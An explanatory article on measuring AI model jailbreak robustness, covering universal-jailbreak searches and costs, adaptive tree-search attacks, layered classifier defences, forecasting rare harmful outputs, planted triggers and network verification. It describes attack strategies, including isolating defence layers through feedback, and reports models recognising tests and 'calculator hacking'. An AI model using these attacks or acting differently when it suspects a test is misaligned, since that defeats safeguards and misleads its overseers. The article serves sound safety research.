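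Other choices also affect the estimated prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $24 was enough to break Grok in the cyber domain. The full paper also gives a more elaborate estimate of $206 for the same domain, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming a result. The ranking is less sensitive to these choices than the prices are. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time, the order of the models never changed.

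### What a null result leaves open

A density of 3 in 1,000 would mean at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the 10^8 combinations, so the search doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For combinations of the kind the expert chose, the limit on the density is 3 in 500.

The judge may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 replies, it missed 24% of those that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every technique, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Filters are another likely reason, since all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model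 began to answer.

Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts its prompts based on the target's replies. They considered these methods too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledged that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

### 620 harmful replies from Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used adaptive methods. The study, first published in June and later extended, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults and misinformation to malware and child exploitation. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

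| Search method | Adapts to replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over many prompts | yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | no | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

(The campaigns of repeated rewriting covered only part of the list of requests, and a different part for each model.)

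Fable 5 produced 620 confirmed harmful replies in Franco's study, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results can be right because the studies defined success differently. In Franco's study, the attacker could write new prompts for every request, and one harmful reply counted as a success. FAR.AI required one method to work on 54 of 72 requests. A model could give a harmful reply to all 72 requests, each time to a different prompt, and still have no universal jailbreak.

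The requests also differed. In Franco's study, Fable 5 did worst in the misinformation subcategory, where about 22% of attempts succeeded. On cybersecurity, one of FAR.AI's five domains, tree search succeeded on 0.6% of requests and persuasive rewording succeeded on none.

The two studies largely agree on fixed techniques. Franco's fixed disguises produced only 17 harmful replies from Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts. Most of the other 603 harmful replies came from adaptive search, which FAR.AI didn't use.

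Franco's percentages also depend on how many judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion together, the success rate against Fable 5 is 2.7% under the four-of-five rule. It would be 4.5% if one judge were enough, and 0.8% if all five had to agree.

Fable 5 also returned no text to 44% of these attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came from not answering. Blocking an attack is still a successful defence, but a system that blocks this readily may also block legitimate requests.

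### Was Fable 5 jailbroken within days?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and reports of jailbreaks followed almost immediately. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It defines a true jailbreak as one that bypasses the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like developing a bioweapon. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), however, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

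The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines*, eleven of them worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN has an interest in a high count, just as Anthropic has an interest in a strict definition.

Researchers at Amazon found and reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that outside experts and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

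Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three levels of jailbreak severity. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filters block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. Its evidence is fairly good for the Amazon report, because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

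So Fable 5 certainly had failing inputs, if the specification is that its filters should stop everything Anthropic set them to stop. But nobody had publicly shown that it had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's mid-July test supports Anthropic on this point, although Anthropic had added a new filter by then, so the people searching in June had faced a slightly weaker system.

### Types of prompt search

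Human experts can draw on experience and invent approaches that aren't on any list, but their skill varies widely. The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages for the November 2026 contest. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, sent one that did.

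An attacker model can do some of the same work automatically. In repeated rewriting, it revises the prompt after reading each refusal from the target. In tree search, it writes several versions at each step, and a scoring model picks the most promising to develop further. Both methods need only black-box access.

Someone with the weights can also use gradients to choose tokens, although Rando and colleagues found that gradients are a poor guide when the input is text. The weights of the four models FAR.AI tested are secret, so an attacker would have to run the gradient search on an open model and hope that the resulting prompt also worked on the target.

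Such transfer between models sometimes takes no effort and sometimes fails. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced four published attacks on AI agents that operate a web browser, using newer models. None of the 40 attempts succeeded, although one of the methods, from 2025, had a published success rate of 98% against GPT-4o. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

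AI agents can also design the search itself, as they did for the record Ramsey graph and the 39-step attack on SHA-256. Neither FAR.AI nor Franco tested this approach on prompts.

### Comparing searches at equal budgets

Franco's success rates aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the number of prompts per attempt varies widely. Persuasive rewording sends one prompt per request. The tree search sends up to 24 if it starts from a single prompt, and repeated rewriting sends up to 96. The fixed disguises send six prompts per request, but each prompt counts as a separate attempt.

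A rough correction is possible for tree search, because about half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, which takes at most three prompts. We can then compare how many requests each method broke with a handful of prompts:

| Method | Prompts per request | Requests broken, Fable 5 | Requests broken, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of tree search | up to 3 | about 2.6% | about 4.8% |
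| One persuasive rewording | 1 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 6 | at most 0.2% | not run |

Against Fable 5, the first step of tree search does about six times as well as persuasion but uses up to three times as many prompts. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt does better than the first step of tree search. No method is best against every model, even when the models are consecutive versions from the same company. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

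About half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came from its first prompts, which were written before it had any replies to learn from. Adapting to the target's replies therefore can't explain all of the method's success. The early successes came from the attacker model's ability to write a plausible new prompt for each request, which a fixed template can't do.

FAR.AI provides a cleaner comparison between expert guidance and random search. At a success rate of 1.8%, 500 random combinations would yield about nine universal jailbreaks for Gemini, whereas the expert's 500 yielded 231. This comparison counts the combinations tested but not the years of practice behind the expert's choices.

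### Why search works without an existence theorem

No theorem guarantees that Grok 4.5 has a universal jailbreak. The search succeeded because universal jailbreaks were common among the prompts it tried. FAR.AI's program sampled readable requests for harmful information, wrapped in techniques that had worked before. Such prompts are a tiny part of the input space, which is almost all gibberish, but about one in 16 of the technique combinations was universal for Grok.

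Failures are likely to cluster near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests because developers don't want a model to refuse everything close to a harmful one. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask almost the same question, and the model has to answer the teacher but not the poisoner. Safety training therefore has to separate many similar requests using a limited number of examples. An attacker only needs to find a place where the boundary is slightly wrong, rather than an isolated point in a vast space.

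Feedback makes the search even easier. Each of the 21 additions in FAR.AI's pool can be present or absent, which gives 2^21, or about two million, selections. If each addition changed the success rate by a fixed amount regardless of the others, a searcher could find the best selection with 21 comparisons, testing each addition separately and keeping those that help. Real techniques interact, but Timm and colleagues could still measure the average effect of each addition across the random sample. The five additions that the expert favoured most compared with random search all raised the success rate.

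Even a refusal can help an attacker if it shows which part of the prompt triggered it. Much of the work on defences since 2025 has made failing prompts rarer and feedback less useful to attackers.

### What the defenders changed

The safeguards that held in FAR.AI's test don't rely only on the model's own training. In May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and replies. OpenAI followed with layered defences in July. Developers can also monitor the model's private reasoning or internal activity, which may reveal a harmful answer even when the visible text is encoded.

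FAR.AI's baseline test, which sent all 360 requests without a jailbreak, shows how much these outer layers block. Anthropic's system blocked every request before Fable 5 began to reply. OpenAI's blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but few about chemistry or explosives, where the model itself had to refuse. Grok's blocked none of the requests about cyberattacks.

Layers multiply the attacker's work if they fail independently. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets past the classifier and one in 100 gets past the model's training. Then one in 10,000 gets past both. But if the system's response shows which layer stopped a prompt, the attacker may be able to work on each layer separately, with about 100 attempts for each, or about 200 in total instead of 10,000. A system that gives the same response whichever layer stops the prompt would prevent this.

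Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past this safety margin gets only a harmless answer. As a result, Fable 5 also refuses more legitimate cybersecurity work. The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts routine coding more often.

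Other defences limit the search. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect and study attacks. An attacker who needs thousands of suspicious prompts may lose the account before finding one that works, a risk that FAR.AI's prices don't include.

### Newer models

All four developers have released newer models since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt, which may include several messages, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 the rates were as follows:

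| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In the November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would give an attacker a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance is probably lower because the attempts resemble one another. Each success broke a model only once, so these rates don't show whether any of the models has a universal jailbreak.

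Rankings can change within months. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), by the security company F5, reported in August that Fable 5 had entered F5's own index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's result. In a later version of the index, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is in third place. But a newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. In Franco's study, tree search and persuasion together succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

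### Cost to find as a measure

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 differ greatly in the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, but whether a failing input exists does little to distinguish them. FAR.AI tried 360 plain requests, without a jailbreak, ten times each. Its judge recorded a harmful reply from GPT-5.6 Sol to one of the requests and harmful replies from Grok 4.5 to 15. The single reply from GPT-5.6 Sol may be a mistake by the judge, but if it is genuine, both models have failing inputs.

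The UK AI Security Institute has seen the same thing over time. Xander Davies, who leads its work on safeguards, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has broken every system it has tested. But the time its experts took to find a universal jailbreak rose 42-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between models released six months apart. A yes-or-no test would not have shown this improvement, because both models were broken.

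Raising the cost of a jailbreak is also a realistic goal for a defender. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models. Its stated aim is to make them "very expensive to produce". A price of $58 deters almost nobody, while a million dollars would stop most criminals but perhaps not a government.

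However, a price applies only to a particular search method. FAR.AI's figures assume an attacker who already has its software and can't adapt to replies. A better algorithm could suddenly reduce the cost, as happened repeatedly with weakened versions of SHA-256.

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can copy it without having to find their own, until the developer blocks it. Anthropic's proposed severity scale therefore scores how easily others can obtain a technique, along with how much it lets them do, how many tasks it works for and how much effort an attack takes. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, put forward a similar scheme in November. By this standard, the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was worse than a new one of the same strength, because anyone could already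 look it up.

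## Estimating rare failures without finding them

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 under the 3/n rule, which would mean 300 failures in 100,000 requests. A developer who can neither find a failing input nor prove that none exists may still be able to estimate how likely failures are at that scale.

The probability of a rare output can sometimes be estimated without finding an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of the hash function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces one given hash would take about 2^256 attempts, but if the function behaves like a random one, each random input has a 2^-256 chance of producing that hash.

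The estimate doesn't prove that a matching input exists. If the function accepts only 200-bit inputs, it can produce at most 2^200 of the 2^256 possible hashes. Most hashes then have no matching input, so their true probability is zero. The estimate of 2^-256 is correct only as an average over all hashes.

### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to make such estimates for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers to a query are harmful, its elicitation probability for harmful answers is about 0.3%.

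A query with an elicitation probability of one in 500 will almost certainly pass a single test, and so will a query with a probability of one in a billion. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can tell the two apart without seeing either fail, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a harmful answer. This takes one run of the model, whereas sampling a one-in-a-million answer would take about a million runs.

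In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. They recorded each model's answer when it always chose the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one test | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
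|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would make about 63% of requests appear to fail at least once.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries from a much smaller test set. Their method has four steps:

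1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
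4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

In an example with invented numbers, the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 10^-6, the tenth highest is 10^-8, and the rest of the top ten lie on a line between them. Their scores are about −2.63 and −2.91, which gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −(11.5 − 27.9)/(−8.0) = −2.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10,000.

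The exponents of the two measured probabilities are 8 and 6, so testing ten times as many queries multiplied the exponent by 0.75. Forecasting from the line assumes that every further tenfold increase does the same.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 (forecast) |
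| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 (forecast) |

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line had passed through an exponent of 5.5 instead of 6 at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about six times higher.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the highest of many random values much as the bell curve describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the highest scores (the tail) form a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that language models should produce this type, so the method has to be judged by its results.

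### How accurate the forecasts were

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests its forecasting method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

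The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and used it to predict the highest. This log-normal method had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The bell curve probably does worse because ordinary queries dominate the fit, and their scores are a poor guide to those of the most dangerous queries.

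The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate of 86%. Both figures are the share of forecasts within a factor of ten, but the 86% covers only misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, while the 72% covers every combination of test size and forecast size, including tests of only 100 queries. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error about fivefold.

The methods differed much more in accuracy at forecasting how common dangerous queries would be. A query counted as dangerous if its elicitation probability was above a threshold such as 50%, and these queries were so rare that the test set was not expected to contain even one. On average, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of their frequency were wrong by a factor of about six or seven, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of at least 2,000.

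One specific sentence doesn't represent all harmful answers well, so Jones and colleagues also sampled hundreds of answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient or step. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

The forecasts can also help a red-teamer with a fixed budget choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by a better one. They were right about which option was more productive in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking whichever option was more often better. When the options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

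All these tests were small enough to check. Popular chatbots answer billions of queries a day, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight at that scale.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, had worked on a narrower problem a few months earlier. They fed random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, to language models with one, two or four layers. For each source of strings, they wanted to estimate how often a model would pick a particular rare token as its top choice for the next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion strings. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

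One approach was importance sampling. The searcher changes the source to favour strings likely to produce the rare token, then corrects for the change. If a successful string is 10,000 times as likely under the new source as under the old one, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which tokens to favour.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a string that produces the rare token. Its best version records the model's final state for each of about 65,000 strings and splits each state into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the token. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the token.

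Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Activation extrapolation assumes that the two parts of a state are independent. If large values of one part never occur together with large values of the other, the model would never reach many of the artificial states. Importance sampling does not make this assumption, and in such small models a gradient-guided search could often find real examples.

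However, importance sampling is a form of red-teaming, so it fails when red-teaming fails. In the SHA-256 example, it would find no matching input and estimate zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest tokens, even in small models, and that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a sample of the model's internal states, keeps the tenth closest to producing the token, makes variations of those, and repeats. It was more accurate than activation extrapolation for the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal for the two-layer model. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, activation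 extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction.

### Estimates for larger models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its prompts. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

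They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value theory to forecast the risk from untested queries, but their scores covered any answer the judge rated harmful rather than one chosen sentence.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only black-box access. It generates prompts from lists of random numbers, then repeatedly keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers and varies them. The researchers used it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. The resulting probabilities apply only to prompts generated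 this way, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often real users will see the behaviour.

### Queries missing from the test

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Even then, the test set may be too small to include the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion real requests would contain about a hundred. If the rare prompts have nothing in common with the ordinary ones, extending a line through the ordinary prompts' scores can't predict these failures.

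Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of cases, perhaps because one model had written all their queries about a given substance from the same instructions. Real prompts are more varied, so a test is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

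Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. For a model instructed never to reveal a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold on new prompts and also lowered the worst-case risk. The gain on the toxic prompts was much smaller.

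### Attackers and planted triggers

Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. An attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal, as the tree searches against Fable 5 did, can soon reach queries that the test source would almost never produce. The forecast estimates the risk from n more queries from that source, so it may be far too low for this attacker.

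A forecast extrapolated from ordinary queries can miss a planted ten-token trigger. These queries don't contain the trigger, so their elicitation probabilities, and the line fitted through the highest ones, can be the same whether or not it exists. The forecast may still be right for ordinary users, who will never type the trigger by accident, but the person who planted it can make the model fail on the first attempt.

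Wu and Hilton suggest testing for hidden behaviour with a source of prompts that could produce any possible input. But the probability that a random prompt contains a ten-token trigger would be far below one in a billion, the probability of the rarest outputs in their experiments. Working in stages doesn't help either if prompts that almost contain the trigger look like any other prompt.

### Models that recognise tests

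A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in a million during testing but one in a thousand in ordinary use, the forecast will be too low, and more tests of the same kind won't correct it.

Recent models often consider that they might be being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It did not necessarily behave differently in all of them, but in its own audit Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour,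 or in which direction. Forecasters need that information to correct for the effect.

One remedy is to test models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

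The predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools available to the model. Better engineering might fix these differences.

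Replaying conversations directly still can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure occurring once in ten million replies would be far below that threshold but would happen about 100 times in a billion replies.

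## Proving that no failing input exists

Testing and forecasting can both miss failures that are rare enough. For some small neural networks, a program called a verifier can either prove that no input in a chosen range makes the network fail or find one that does. Verifiers are far from being able to handle language models, but developers can still get some guarantees by limiting what a model can receive or do.

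### Collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

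Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, so simulations always leave some encounters untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead searched for any input that would violate one of ten properties. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
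| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | timed out |
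| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real fault. The verifier produced an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. A verifier checks only the property it is given, so people still have to decide whether that property is the right one.

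### Splitting and bounding

A verifier covers infinitely many inputs by calculating limits on the output for a range of inputs at once. If those limits are too loose to rule out a failure, it splits the range and recalculates the limits for each part.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their verifier, Reluplex, with a network that has one input, x, and two ReLU units. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and any output above 1.2 is a failure.

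1. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't rule out a failure. The limit is loose because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
2. Split the range at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0, so the output is between 0 and 1.
3. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0, so the output is again between 0 and 1.

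The two parts cover the whole range, so no input fails. If the limit had been 0.9, the second step would have produced a failing input, because the output there equals x and reaches 1 at x = 1.

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on whether its input is positive. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly find its largest output. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of on and off.

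Reluplex skips nearly all of them. It lets a unit's value temporarily break the ReLU rule, tries to repair it, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Each split also tightens the limits on other units, and the tighter limits often fix those units as on or off. In many cases, splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier split that caused it and discards every split made since. For the first property in the table, it made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

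These results fall slightly short of mathematical proof because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The same method can check for adversarial examples. Katz and colleagues found that, at one test point, changing each input by up to 0.025 never altered the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 did. Gradient search could have found the change that altered the advice, but it could not have proved that no change of up to 0.025 would.

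### From 300 units to a language model

Later verifiers can handle much larger networks, mostly image classifiers. They usually check whether any small change to one picture would alter its label. A language model is much harder to verify. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 hidden units each and computes all of them for every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 4.7 billion values, compared with 300 for an ACAS Xu network. Its attention layers also multiply variables by one another, so fixing which units are on and off would not reduce the model to linear equations.

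Specifying what to verify is also difficult. Each ACAS Xu property is a set of inequalities on a few numbers, but nobody knows how to write an inequality that picks out every reply that would help someone build a bomb. A developer could train a second network to detect such replies and try to prove that it never flags the model's output, but the proof would not rule out harmful replies that the second network misses.

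### How hard verification can be

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input is NP-complete, and so as hard as 3-SAT, the standard example of a hard search problem. In 3-SAT, the searcher has a list of clauses with at most three variables each, such as "A or B or not C", and must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses.

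A small network can represent any such list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can handle the example clause by computing

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

For each clause, the network computes 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For a list of 100 clauses, it adds up the results. If we define a total of 100 as a failure, the network has a failing input exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Inputs between 0 and 1 could produce a total of 100 even when no such choice exists, but x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so the definition of failure can also require this expression to be zero for every input. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

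Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification stays hard for networks with only two layers and one output, over any range of inputs that has some volume, so deep networks and complicated input ranges are not the cause of this difficulty.

Failures are also easier to prove than their absence. Anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it, but there may be no comparably short proof that a safe network is safe. Complexity theorists use the name coNP for the class of problems like this, where a "no" answer has a short proof but a "yes" answer may not. Yao, whose claims that failures are inevitable don't hold up, also argues that verifying the safety of sufficiently flexible AI systems is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

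The hardness results for transformers are stronger. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified type in which each position attends to exactly one other position instead of combining information from many. They proved that deciding whether two such transformers always agree is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, this takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformers, even if P = NP. Großmann reports that verifying simple properties of these transformers is just as hard.

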